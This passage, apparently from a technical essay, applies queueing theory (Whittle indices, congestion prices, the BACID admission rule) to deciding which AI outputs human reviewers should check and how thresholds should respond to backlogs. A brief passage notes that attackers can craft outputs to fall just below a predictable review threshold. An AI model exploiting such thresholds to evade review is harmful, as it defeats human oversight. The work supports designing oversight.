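A reviewer who spends a short moment on the early answer costs λ per hour and finishes at a rate of μ per hour, and finishing saves V₁. Escalation and expiry happen at the same rates with or without the reviewer, so they don't affect the comparison. Reviewing now and waiting are therefore equally good if λ = μV₁. Substituting for V₁ and V₂ and solving for λ gives the early index:

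W₁ = μ[c₁(μ + δ) + γc₂] / [δ(μ + δ + γ)] = 6 × 16.5 ÷ 3.75 = $26.40 per hour

At this charge, V₂ is $5.60 and V₁ is $4.40, and six times $4.40 is indeed $26.40.

Two simpler scores give very different values. One is based only on the current harm rate, as if the answer could never escalate, and equals μc₁/δ, or $12. The other is based on all the harm expected if nobody ever reviews the answer, as if a review now were the only chance to catch the error. That harm is (c₁ + γc₂/δ)/(δ + γ) = $14, so the score is 6 × 14 = $84.

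The Whittle index lies between them because it includes the option of reviewing later. The next table gives the total expected loss from harm and reviewer time under three plans.

| Price of reviewer time per hour | Review now | Review only if it escalates | Never review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $3.42 | $3.74 | $14.00 |
| $50 | $8.03 | $6.82 | $14.00 |
| $130 | $20.34 | $15.03 | $14.00 |

At $20, a team using the $12 score would leave the answer alone even though reviewing it is cheaper. At $50, a team using the $84 score would review the answer at once even though waiting is cheaper. One time in three, the answer expires before it escalates, and the team doesn't have to review it.

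The option to wait is worth more when reviewers are faster. Catching the error early is worth $9.20 if a reviewer finishes one review an hour, but only $2.29 at 60 reviews an hour, because a reviewer can then deal with an escalated answer almost immediately. These figures also assume that a reviewer starts on an escalated answer at once, which a backlog can prevent.

### When early reviews are quicker

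In the example, early and late reviews take equally long, but escalation can make an error harder to fix. If reviewing the escalated answer took an hour instead of ten minutes, its index would fall from $120 to $20, while the early index would rise from $26.40 to $84. At a price between $20 and $84, no reviewer would review the answer after it escalated, so a review now would be the only chance. The team should then reverse its priority and review quiet answers before escalated ones.

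Hu and colleagues study this choice for moderate and urgent customers, such as hospital patients. Moderate customers can become urgent while they wait, and urgent ones can improve. Their modified cμ/θ index also counts the cost that a customer may cause after changing type. With the help-page numbers, and assuming that escalated answers never improve, the index is 84 for the early answer and 120 for the escalated one.

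The value of 84 does not contradict the Whittle index of 26.4, because Hu and colleagues use their index only to rank the two types. In this example, both indices put the escalated answer first, and both reverse the order if late reviews take an hour. The difference matters if other work competes for the reviewer. If that work is worth $50 an hour, a team that compared it with 84 would review the early answer before doing that work, which the table shows is a mistake.

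Serving customers in the wrong order can also create work. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, ten urgent and twenty moderate customers arrive per hour. An urgent customer takes an hour of service and a moderate one takes 24 minutes, but two-thirds of the moderate customers become urgent if nobody serves them. Serving everyone promptly takes 18 servers, whereas waiting until customers become urgent takes more than 23. With 20 servers and priority for urgent customers, the queue has two stable levels, one with no backlog and one with a long backlog. In the simulation, it stayed near one level for a while and then moved to the other. The modified index avoids the long backlog by serving moderate customers first.

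### Scores in content moderation

Moderation platforms already score posts on some of the same factors. Meta considers how severe a post's harm could be, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes review queues that rank posts by a value based on predicted views, predicted severity and review time. It also cites a metric that multiplies severity by predicted future views plus a constant.

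Future views times severity corresponds to c/δ for a post with a steady audience. For a post that might go viral, it corresponds to the $84 score, because it includes all the future harm and leaves out the chance to review the post once it starts to spread. A platform that can react quickly would spend too much reviewer time on posts that haven't started to spread if it used this score.

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) comes closer to the escalating answer. It models a moderation queue in which the cost of leaving a post unreviewed is uncertain and changes over time. The aim is to minimise the views that rule-breaking posts collect before review. Nobody knows which posts break the rules until they are reviewed, so the paper uses a probability from a machine-learning model instead. Estimating the expected harm directly would require complete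 view histories of rule-breaking posts, which are hard to collect because removing the posts cuts their histories short.

### Risk and the value of a review

None of the moderation scores includes q, the chance that a review helps. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested how much it matters. Their score for an AI-generated answer is

risk of error × ease of correction × impact ÷ review cost.

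These terms correspond to p, q, the harm from an error and the review time. The score is therefore close to the Whittle index of an output that stays the same while it waits.

Park and colleagues built a benchmark of 720 answers from 60 facts in a financial question-answering dataset and 60 in a dataset of scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong in one of five controlled ways, such as a changed number, an unsupported addition or an overstated scope. The other half were correct and written in a matching style. Simulated reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144, and fixed rules determined which errors they could repair from the evidence.

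| Ranking | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Risk only | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Full score | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The 144 reviews could cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers, and both scores came close to that limit. But about 43 of the errors reviewed under the risk-only ranking were repairable, compared with about 102 under the full score. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues kept the same risk estimates and changed only the ranking. Adding ease of correction lowered the share of wrong answers left after repair from 76.7% to 60.0%. Adding impact as well raised the share to 66.7%, because reviewers then spent time on severe errors that were unrepairable under the rules.

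However, with errors weighted by severity, the full score left 66.8% of the wrongness unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for risk alone. In the run that Park and colleagues break down, none of the 60 answers with an overstated scope received a review.

This result comes partly from the benchmark's design. Park and colleagues set the ease of correction by hand for each type of error, from 1.00 for a changed number to 0.09 for an overstated scope, and their repair rules also depend on the type. They describe ease of correction as a property of the benchmark and make no claim about how people behave. Each value is the product of two ratings, which measure whether the evidence shows what to correct and how clear the correction is. When Park and colleagues raised both ratings by 0.2, the full score did slightly worse than risk alone, leaving 88.8% of wrong answers after repair. When they changed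 the ratings at random by up to 0.3, the full score still won in 84% of trials.

Withdrawing an answer also earns no credit under the repair rules. A reviewer who can't work out the correct scope of a scientific claim can still take the claim down, which ends the harm. If an organisation allows this, q could be high for the errors that the full score ranked last. The experiment supports including q in the ranking, but a team would have to measure q with its own reviewers.

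### An index for radiologists who check AI diagnoses

*When AI Is Not Enough* (Cai and Zychlinski, 2025) models a radiology department in which an AI system sorts scans into a suspected-positive and a suspected-negative queue, and radiologists then confirm or correct each result. Every patient waits for a final diagnosis, and those who wait too long may leave. Both queues contain some of the AI system's mistakes, and correcting them brings an extra benefit.

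The department can't tell ill and healthy patients apart within a queue, so Cai and Zychlinski average over them. Their index for a queue is

c̄μ̄/θ̄ + b f μ_f

where c̄, μ̄ and θ̄ are the queue's average waiting cost, review rate and rate of leaving. The waiting cost includes the losses when patients leave. In the added term, f is the share of scans that the AI system put in the wrong queue, μ_f is the rate at which radiologists review those scans, and b is the benefit of correcting one. If the AI system makes no mistakes, f is zero and the index is the ordinary cμ/θ index. Cai and Zychlinski prove that their rule is asymptotically optimal for large departments.

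The paper compares the Whittle index with the ordinary cμ/θ rule, which treats every AI result as correct. The table applies both formulas to the paper's example, in which 25% of patients are ill, the AI system correctly identifies 85% of healthy patients, and correcting a missed illness is worth 15 times as much as correcting a false alarm.

| Index | Suspected positive | Suspected negative |
|---|---|---|
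| Ordinary cμ/θ | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| Adjusted, if the AI system detects 85% of illnesses | 21.7 | 20.9 |
| Adjusted, if the AI system detects 80% of illnesses | 21.5 | 23.6 |

The ordinary rule always puts suspected positives first. The adjusted rule does the same when the AI system misses 15% of illnesses, but puts suspected negatives first when it misses 20%, because more ill patients are then in the suspected-negative queue. In simulations with three and six radiologists, the adjusted rule did much better when the AI system was moderately accurate, and its advantage disappeared as accuracy improved. Cai and Zychlinski chose the costs and rates, so the size of the advantage in a real hospital is unknown.

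The model also includes an *anchoring effect*, meaning that radiologists take longer to overturn a wrong AI result than to confirm a correct one of the same kind. This lowers μ_f and can change which queue comes first. If the effect is strong enough, the harms in the model exceed the benefits of correction, and Cai and Zychlinski suggest that a hospital might then do better without AI sorting. The negative total is not enough to show this, because patients also wait in a department without AI.

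Cai and Zychlinski assume that radiologists correct every AI error, and they leave to future work the case where anchoring makes radiologists miss some. Multiplying the added term by q allows for missed errors. With that change, the suspected-negative queue in the last row of the table comes first only if radiologists catch at least about 70% of the AI system's errors. If they catch fewer, the suspected positives should come first, because a review of the suspected negatives would too often confirm a wrong result.

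## When is a review worth the delay it causes?

The price of reviewer time, λ, determines how high an output's Whittle index must be to justify a review. This price must account for both the work that one more review displaces and the waiting it causes. An example with three classes of output shows how to calculate both.

### A reviewer with no time to spare

One reviewer has 60 minutes an hour and catches every error. Outputs that don't go to review take effect at once.

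| Class | Outputs per hour | Minutes per review | Error probability | Loss per error | Loss prevented per review | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 20% | $100 | $20 | $1.00 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 5% | $100 | $5 | $2.50 |
| C | 30 | 2 | 1% | $300 | $3 | $1.50 |

Reviewing every output would take 124 minutes of work each hour. A reviewer who starts with the outputs most likely to be wrong spends 40 minutes on class A and the other 20 on ten outputs from class B, which prevents $90 of expected loss an hour. Ranking by expected loss per output gives the same order and the same $90.

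If an output doesn't change while it waits, its Whittle index is the loss prevented per minute of review. Ranking by this index puts class B first and class C second. Each hour, the reviewer spends 24 minutes on class B and 36 minutes on 18 of the 30 outputs in class C, which prevents $114 in losses.

The price of reviewer time is then $1.50 a minute, because a minute spent on anything else comes out of class C. If a review takes t minutes and an error costs L, the review is worthwhile when pL/t is at least λ, so the threshold for the error probability is

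p ≥ λt/L.

At $1.50 a minute, the thresholds are 30% for class A, 3% for class B and 1% for class C. Class A is the riskiest class, but it goes unreviewed because its 20% error probability is below its threshold. One class A review prevents $20 of loss, while ten class C reviews take the same time and prevent $30. Class A would qualify for review if each review took less than 13 minutes and 20 seconds.

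### How long outputs wait

This plan uses every minute of the hour, which works only if outputs arrive at regular intervals. Suppose instead that they arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, a pattern called a *Poisson process*. For a single reviewer who takes outputs in order of arrival, the *Pollaczek–Khinchine formula* gives the mean wait before a review begins:

mean wait = a × E[S²] ÷ [2(1 − ρ)]

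Here a is the number of outputs sent to review per minute, E[S²] is the average of the squared review time, and ρ is utilisation. The wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%. The wait depends on the squared review time because more outputs arrive during a long review, and each of them waits longer for it to end.

If every review takes two minutes, E[S²] is 4 and utilisation is 2a, so the formula becomes

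mean wait = 2a/(1 − 2a).

The average wait is four minutes at 80% utilisation and nine minutes at 90%. At 100%, which the $114 plan requires, the backlog never stabilises and the average wait keeps growing.

Waits in real queues can be longer. If review times still average two minutes but follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, the mean wait doubles. Bursts of arrivals also lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo use an approximation for busy queues in which the wait depends on how much the gaps between arrivals vary. If every review takes two minutes, gaps with three times the variance of a Poisson process would make the wait about three times as long. An AI system that finishes a large batch of outputs at once could easily produce such bursts.

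### The delay that one more review adds

If a outputs arrive per minute and each waits 2a/(1 − 2a) minutes, they accumulate 2a²/(1 − 2a) item-minutes of waiting per minute, where an item-minute is one output waiting for one minute. The derivative with respect to a is the waiting that one more review adds:

4a(1 − a)/(1 − 2a)²

This total is the additional output's own wait, 2a/(1 − 2a), plus the delay it causes for other outputs. Every output that arrives before the reviewer next catches up may wait up to two minutes longer, and a busy reviewer takes a long time to catch up.

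Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, give a formula for the average delay that one review of length x imposes on others:

ax/[2(1 − ρ)] × [aE[S²]/(1 − ρ) + x]

The next table applies it to a queue of two-minute reviews. The last column is for a single 20-minute review in the same queue.

| Utilisation | Output's own wait (minutes) | Delay imposed on others (item-minutes) | Total | Delay imposed by a 20-minute review |
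|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 110 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 24 | 560 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 99 | 1,710 |
| 95% | 19 | 380 | 399 | 5,510 |

An output's own wait for review is a poor guide to the delay it causes other outputs. At 90% utilisation, the output waits nine minutes and adds 90 minutes to the others' total wait. The delay also grows faster than the length of the review. At 80% utilisation, a review that takes ten times as long causes 28 times as much delay.

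Guo, Jasin and Lin (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification*, split the cost of congestion into the same two parts. In their model, a router sends classification jobs to several language models and decides after each answer whether to ask another one or stop. The router minimises the combined cost of errors, fees and delay. At the optimum, each language model has a congestion price equal to the delay cost of one more query, and the router makes a query only if the information is worth the fee plus that price.

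The prices and the loads depend on each other. Guo and colleagues prove that only one set of loads is optimal, although different routing rules can produce it. In experiments with two types of job and specialised models, their rule lowered total cost by an average of 5.8%, and by up to 24.4%, compared with a rule that counted service time but ignored waiting. The servers were machines with known speeds, so savings of this size may not carry over to human reviewers.

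### Counting the cost of waiting

Suppose each output sent to review costs $0.10 for every minute before its review begins, because somebody needs the result. All class B outputs still go to review. One more class C review prevents $3 of loss, so it is worthwhile if it adds less than 30 minutes of waiting, summed across all outputs sent to review. The added waiting reaches 30 minutes at 82% utilisation, or 24.6 reviews an hour, of which 12 are for class B and about 12.6 for class C.

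| Class C reviews per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait (minutes) | Loss prevented per hour | Waiting cost per hour | Net gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.7 | $60 | $1 | $59 |
| 12.6 | 82% | 4.6 | $98 | $11 | $87 |
| 17.0 | 97% | 30 | $111 | $87 | $24 |
| 18 | 100% | No limit | $114 | No limit | None |

Class C reviews fall from 18 an hour to about 12.6, and the reviewer is now idle for almost 11 minutes an hour. This idle time keeps the queue short. Filling most of it with 4.4 more class C reviews would prevent another $13 of loss but add $76 in waiting costs.

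Class C is still the last class worth reviewing, so the price of a two-minute review is still $1.50 a minute and the thresholds for classes B and C stay the same. But the share of class C that the reviewer can take before the price reaches $1.50 falls from 60% to 42%. Since the outputs in class C all look alike, the firm has to choose among them at random.

A flat price per minute is no longer accurate for class A. At 82% utilisation, one 20-minute review adds about 670 item-minutes of waiting, which costs $67, so the threshold rises from 30% to 67%. A single price for all reviewer time works well if reviews are similar in length or the queue is so long that displaced work is the main cost. Otherwise, long reviews need a higher charge per minute than short ones.

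These figures use a fixed review rate, regardless of backlog. A rule that depends on the queue's length can do better. Naor showed this in 1969 by proving that it is best to stop admitting customers once the queue reaches a certain length. *A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024) restates this result.

### If each sender decides alone

In the third row of the table, the senders decide whether to request a review and consider only their own waiting time. This could happen in a company where each team runs its own AI tools but all teams share one reviewer. A sender gains $3 from a class C review, so senders keep requesting reviews until the wait reaches 30 minutes, which cancels that gain. They then send about 17 class C outputs an hour.

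The senders of class C gain nothing, since each review prevents $3 of loss and costs $3 in waiting. Class B now also waits 30 minutes, which costs $36 an hour. The net gain is $24, compared with $59 from reviewing class B alone, so the team would be better off if nobody could request a class C review.

Jacobovic and Levering (2023), in *Minimizing the externalities variance in a LCFS-PR M/G/1 queue under various constraints*, describe this kind of overuse as a market failure that a toll can correct. Each customer pays the expected loss that joining the queue causes to others. In the example, the right toll is $2.54 per two-minute review. Adding $0.46 for the sender's own wait brings the full price to $3, and senders stop at 12.6 reviews an hour.

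A similar result holds if customers also choose how long their service lasts. According to *Regulation of a single-server queue* (2020), an optimal price for service time equals the expected delay the customer imposes on others. Jacobovic and Mandjes note that nobody has proved this for prices that can change with the state of the queue.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes congestion pricing for the review of AI output in fields where errors are very harmful. Submissions above a limit enter the review queue only after the submitter has waited in person at an office that checks identity. The wait is meant to impose a burden that an automated sender cannot avoid by running more copies of its software. The paper presents the mechanism only to show that its requirements can be met together, and advises against using it in this form because of its drawbacks. Within a company, charging each team's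 review budget would be simpler.

### When the reviewer chooses how long to look

So far, each review has had a fixed length. Bartolucci and Vivo let the reviewer decide how long to spend on each AI draft. A quick look gives the reviewer an estimate p of the probability that the draft contains an error. After r hours of review, the probability that an error remains is

p × e^(−κr)

where κ measures how effective the review is. The first minutes catch the most errors, and later minutes catch fewer. At κ = 2 per hour, the remaining risk halves about every 21 minutes.

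Let L be the loss from an error that escapes, and let d be the congestion cost of an hour of reviewer time. Bartolucci and Vivo write θ for d, but θ is also the rate of leaving in the cμ/θ rule. The reviewer minimises

d × r + L × p × e^(−κr).

At the start of a review, the expected loss falls at a rate of κLp per hour, while the cost rises at a rate of d per hour. Starting is therefore worthwhile only if p is above the threshold

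p* = d/(κL).

This has the same form as the earlier threshold λt/L, with 1/κ in place of the fixed review time t. Above the threshold, the best review time is

r = (1/κ) × ln(p/p*).

Because of the logarithm, doubling the error probability adds the same amount of time to any review, about 21 minutes at κ = 2. Under the formula, the reviewer stops when the remaining risk has fallen to p*, so every reviewed draft leaves with that probability of an error, and a higher threshold lets more errors through even among reviewed drafts.

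### How the queue sets its own threshold

The congestion cost d is not a free choice. A low d leads to long reviews, long reviews fill the queue, and a full queue makes reviewer time expensive. A high d leads to short reviews and, if this shortens the queue, makes reviewer time cheap. Bartolucci and Vivo look for a *fixed point*, a value of d that produces a queue with exactly that congestion cost. They calculate the cost as

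d = (cost per hour of waiting) × (drafts per hour) × (increase in mean wait per extra hour of reviewer time per draft),

with the mean wait from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. There can be several fixed points, and Bartolucci and Vivo report the smallest stable one, which has the least congestion.

Their formula understates the delay caused by an hour of review in two ways. First, it wrongly multiplies by the number of drafts per hour, although the increase in mean wait already equals the total waiting caused by one extra hour on one draft. At their example's rate of 0.75 drafts an hour, this lowers d by a quarter. Second, it holds the average squared review time fixed, although longer reviews increase it. In the earlier queue of two-minute reviews at 80% utilisation, one more minute on one review delays other items by 12 minutes in total, and holding the average square fixed would leave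 out four of those minutes.

The example compares two mixes of drafts that differ only in that drafts with warning signs are more common in the second. In both, a reviewer receives 0.75 drafts an hour, an hour of waiting costs 0.5, an escaped error costs 2, and κ is 2. Each escaped error also gives the same reviewer an average of 1.5 hours of repair work. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published ones.

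| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that contain an error | 40% | 69% |
| Congestion cost d | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Review threshold p* | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Drafts reviewed | 75% | 90% |
| Average review time per draft | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Utilisation, including repairs | 50% | 62% |
| Mean wait | 0.75 hours | 1.76 hours |
| Drafts with an escaped error | 9% | 32% |

The riskier mix triples the threshold. A draft with a 20% chance of an error gets a 19-minute review in the ordinary mix and none in the riskier one. If the chance is 50%, the review shrinks from 46 minutes to 13. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers for illustration. Few organisations would keep an AI system that is wrong 40% of the time, let alone 69%, so the example shows the direction of the effect rather than its likely size.

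### Should scrutiny fall when risk rises?

Bartolucci and Vivo call it "a troubling response" that reviewers check each draft less carefully just when more drafts are wrong. Busy periods are often risky too. The paper mentions peak hours in customer service, end-of-quarter reporting and urgent legal work, which can bring both more cases and harder ones. A safety team would probably want the opposite rule, with closer checks when the AI system is doing badly.

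The reviewer's limited time is part of the answer. Even with the higher threshold, people look at 90% of drafts instead of 75%, because so many more drafts are above it. They catch slightly more errors, 37 per 100 drafts instead of 31, but the number of errors grows faster, so the share caught falls from 77% to 54%. Keeping the old threshold would catch more errors but make waits much longer.

Bartolucci and Vivo's formulas let us compare the two thresholds, and one between them, for the riskier mix. The last column gives the total cost of waiting and escaped errors.

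| Threshold | Mean wait | Drafts with an escaped error | Cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.106 (unchanged) | 2.8 hours | 11% | 1.60 |
| 0.20 | 1.7 hours | 20% | 1.24 |
| 0.329 (fixed point) | 1.8 hours | 32% | 1.51 |

The basic argument is sound, because when the queue is crowded, accepting some loss of scrutiny by raising the threshold is better than leaving it where it was. But the reviewers in the model raise it too far. A threshold of 0.20 gives both a shorter wait and fewer escaped errors than the fixed point. At the fixed point, reviewers count a loss of 2 for each escaped error but leave out the congestion from repairing it, which would add another 1.97 (1.5 hours at 1.316 an hour). The objection is therefore partly right, since more than half of the increase in the threshold in this example is a mistake.

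If errors in busy periods are more serious as well as more frequent, the loss L rises together with d, and the threshold could even fall. A firm that uses the same L all year would miss this.

A predictable threshold can also be exploited. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that attackers who learn which cases get little review can aim just below the threshold, and suggest random checks as a remedy in settings such as fraud detection and content moderation. In the three-class example, an attacker would only need to make a harmful output look like class A.

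### How people respond to a crowded queue

Human reviewers may not follow the formula, though earlier theory gives similar advice. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) studied a service provider who runs imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. Under certain conditions, the provider should settle for less certainty as the queue grows. Sometimes the best decision goes against the test results.

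Kremer and de Véricourt (2023), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, tested such a model in the laboratory and found that people reacted too little to congestion. They stopped testing too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long, so their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than they could have been. The experiment did not involve AI outputs, but if reviewers of AI outputs behave the same way, telling them to be careful will not solve the problem, because they need to check more in quiet periods and less in busy ones. A displayed price or a target review time might help.

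At the software company that He and colleagues studied, each change got less scrutiny as the review load grew, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts, but it is less clear that reviewers saved their attention for the riskiest changes. After adjusting for size, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month. This could mean that reviewers looked harder at AI-written code, or that developers used AI for more complicated work. The data don't include an estimate of each change's risk, so they can't show whether the threshold was in the right place.

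### Alternatives to a higher threshold

Bartolucci and Vivo assume a fixed number of reviewers and a fixed flow of drafts, but an organisation can change both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors in the queue to measure how many errors reviewers catch at normal workloads, which would reveal a loss of scrutiny that approval counts don't show.

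The price of reviewer time helps with this choice because it measures what extra capacity is worth. In the three-class example without waiting costs, a second reviewer would prevent another $72 of loss an hour. The price would fall from $1.50 to $1.00 a minute and the class A threshold from 30% to 20%, so the reviewers would start reviewing class A. If a reviewer costs less than $72 an hour, hiring a second one is better than leaving class A unchecked.

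*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, covers cases where the expected wait for a human is longer than the time in which an agent's action can be undone. Its options are to add staff, send fewer actions to people, or block the action. Blocking could suit class A, where each unreviewed output causes an expected loss of $20. If releasing one brings less than $20 of benefit on average, the firm should block the whole class.

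Adding reviewers does not always increase the hours spent on review. Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, model AI workflows that fail for unknown reasons and can either attempt a repair or ask an expert for a diagnosis. When experts are scarce, it can be best to ask while one is free, because nobody may be available after a failed repair. With more experts, the workflow can try the repair first and ask only if it fails, which saves expert time when the repair works. In other cases, a larger pool leads to more requests because expert time is less scarce.

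Zhou and colleagues built a control rule that compares the benefit of a diagnosis with a charge per unit of expert time and the predicted wait. They tested it on repair results for 177 software defects, with a simulated queue for the experts. Compared with automated repair alone, the rule raised the share of work finished on time by 3.27 percentage points and the net value by 1.85%. The gain in net value remains uncertain because it varied between software projects.

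## How should the threshold follow backlogs and staffing?

A threshold based on the long-run average value of reviewer time suits an average hour. When the queue is long or few reviewers are on shift, their time is worth more, and a team that keeps the same threshold sends too much to review.

### An average price on a small night shift

Suppose the team in the three-class example still averages 60 minutes of reviewer time an hour, but now has 100 minutes an hour during the twelve daytime hours and 20 during the twelve at night. Outputs arrive at a steady rate day and night and expire soon afterwards, so night work cannot wait until morning. At the long-run price of $1.50 a minute, the team reviews all of class B and 60% of class C. During the day, this policy prevents $114 of loss an hour and leaves 40 minutes of reviewer time unused each hour. At night, it still sends reviewers 60 minutes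 of work an hour, but they have time for only 20. If they take outputs in order of arrival, they review about a third of what they are sent from each class and prevent $38 of loss an hour.

Setting a separate price for each shift raises the average losses prevented over both shifts from $76 to $108 an hour. During the day, the price falls to $1.00, and the reviewers take all of classes B and C and some of class A, which prevents $166 in losses an hour. At night, the price rises to $2.50, and they review only class B, which prevents $50 an hour.

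A backlog also raises the price of a review. Suppose 50 outputs are waiting for the reviewer who receives 24.6 two-minute reviews an hour, and waiting costs $0.10 a minute. If the team sends one more class C output, it waits 100 minutes. The queue takes about nine hours to clear, and each of the roughly 230 outputs that arrive in that time waits up to two minutes longer. The extra review costs about $56 in waiting and prevents $3 of loss. Even if the team sends no more class C outputs until the queue clears, the review costs about $17.

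### Reviewers are not available on demand

A related flaw of the Whittle index is that it assumes a reviewer will start at any moment if the output is worth the charge. This assumption comes from Whittle's relaxation. *Scheduling in Wireless Networks using Whittle Index Theory* (2022) points out that the best policy under this relaxation sometimes breaks the limit that applies at each moment.

This can reverse the decision about the help-page answer that may escalate. At a price of $50 an hour, reviewing it now costs $8.03, and reviewing it only if it escalates costs $6.82, provided that a reviewer then starts at once. Suppose instead that an escalated answer waits an hour on average for a reviewer, and that the wait ends at a constant rate of 1 per hour. During the wait, the answer does $10 of harm an hour and may expire. Once a reviewer starts, the remaining cost is (10 + 50) ÷ 6.5 = $9.23.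 From the moment of escalation, the expected cost is therefore

(10 + 1 × 9.23) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = $12.82,

and the expected cost of leaving the early answer alone is

(1 + 1 × 12.82) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = $9.21.

Reviewing immediately still costs $8.03, so it is now the better choice. The decision switches to immediate review once the average wait exceeds about 24 minutes. With a one-hour wait, the highest price at which the early answer is worth reviewing immediately rises from $26.40 to about $64 an hour.

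A backlog therefore makes reviewer time more valuable, but it also makes early review more valuable for outputs that can get worse. A team that responds to a growing queue only by raising its threshold could turn away outputs whose review it can no longer safely postpone.

### A rule that reads the queue

Lykouris and Weng designed an algorithm called BACID, short for Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay, which adjusts admissions to the current queue. It sorts posts into types. In the basic version, the platform knows each type's lifetime, review speed and distribution of harm scores; another version learns the distributions from reviews. When a post arrives, the algorithm works as follows:

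1. It keeps the post if the average harm score of its type is zero or negative, and removes it otherwise.
2. It estimates the loss from leaving the post to the AI system as r × ℓ, where r is the expected loss per period under that default and ℓ is the post's lifetime in periods.
3. It estimates the delay that a review would cause by Q, the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
4. It admits the post to review if β × r × ℓ is at least Q, where β is a fixed weight.
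5. For the next review, it chooses the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and takes the oldest post of that type.

The weight is β = 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime. A larger β admits more posts and makes them wait longer.

Lykouris and Weng simulated a platform with two types of post, each with harm scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The last four rows of the table apply the algorithm's formulas to posts with a lifetime of 500 periods.

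| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm score | −1 | 0.1 |
| New posts per period | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Decision without review | Keep | Remove |
| Expected loss per period, r | 0.083 | 0.351 |
| Loss over the post's lifetime, rℓ | 41.7 | 175.5 |
| Weighted loss, βrℓ | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Most posts already waiting at which BACID admits another | 1 | 5 |

The platform has nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and then two for 1,000 periods, and this cycle repeats 100 times. Nine reviewers finish 0.45 posts per period on average, and two finish 0.1. Under BACID, at most eight posts are waiting when seven reviewers leave. The remaining two need about 80 periods to clear them, well within the posts' lifetime. A fixed rule that always admits type 2 adds about 300 posts to the backlog in each stretch with two reviewers and clears only about 200 in the next stretch with nine.

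### How well BACID performs

Lykouris and Weng measure a rule by its *regret*, which is its average loss per period minus that of an idealised benchmark with the same review capacity but no delay from reviews. In the simulation, the benchmark loses about 17 per period by the formulas above, and leaving every post to the AI system loses about 79, a regret of about 61. Lykouris and Weng report that BACID's regret stayed close to 0, even as they varied the lifetime from 50 to 500 periods, while the regret of rules that ignore the queue generally grew in proportion to the lifetime.

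One of these rules used the arrival rates and staffing in every period to admit just enough posts to fill the reviewers' time. It still did much worse than BACID, which uses no forecasts. The comparison somewhat understates the value of forecasting, because a planner who left some of the reviewers' time free would do better than this rule.

The theoretical results describe how regret grows with lifetime. In one example, a post arrives in every period, and the reviewers can handle half the posts. Leaving everything to the AI system has regret of at least rℓ/2, and sending everything to people has regret of at least rℓ/6 over a long enough run. A fixed threshold is no safer in the worst case, because every arriving post could be of a type it excludes.

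BACID's regret is at most on the order of w√(Kℓₘₐₓ) + K, where w is the number of periods within which the benchmark can postpone reviews without penalty. Quadrupling every lifetime doubles the main term of this bound but quadruples the regret of the two simple rules in the example. Lykouris and Weng also prove that in some settings every deterministic stationary rule has a regret of at least √ℓₘₐₓ/6, so no such rule can improve on square-root growth in ℓₘₐₓ in general.

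However, the guarantee may be too loose to be useful to a particular team. With the constants from Lykouris and Weng's proof and w = 1, the bound for the simulated platform is about 77, which is worse than the AI-only regret of 61. The simulation is better evidence that BACID works at this scale, but it assumes perfect reviewers and posts that do constant harm throughout their lifetime.

### Queue length as a price

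Dividing BACID's admission rule by β gives

r × ℓ ≥ Q/β.

The right-hand side is the threshold for sending a post to review, measured in harm. On the simulated platform, each waiting post raises the threshold for its type by 31.6. A type 1 post would cause a loss of 41.7, so BACID admits it when zero or one type 1 posts are waiting (a threshold of 0 or 31.6), but not when two are (63.2). BACID admits a type 2 post when up to five of that type are waiting (a threshold of 158).

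The price rises by 31.6 with each admission and falls by the same amount with each finished review. If reviewers leave or posts surge, admissions outpace finished reviews and the price rises, with no forecast needed. Lykouris and Weng's proof uses the queue lengths as multipliers on the capacity limits, just as Whittle's relaxation uses λ. The scheduling rule uses the same prices. When both queues are full, they hold six type 2 posts and two type 1 posts, so the reviewers work on type 2.

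A Whittle index, by contrast, measures the value of reviewing an output and doesn't change with the length of the queue. BACID uses a simpler measure of value, which counts all the harm expected if nobody ever reviews the post, like the $84 score for the help-page answer. It decides whether to admit each post only once, on arrival, and doesn't lower a waiting post's value as its remaining lifetime runs out. A team could use a Whittle index for the value and the queue length to set the threshold, but Lykouris and Weng's guarantee doesn't cover that combination.

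BACID also sets a separate threshold for each type of post, although all types share the same reviewers. With hundreds of types, each queue can be short while the total wait is long. Lykouris and Weng's version for many types therefore groups posts that take about equally long to review and counts all the posts waiting in the group.

### Queue limits and tolls

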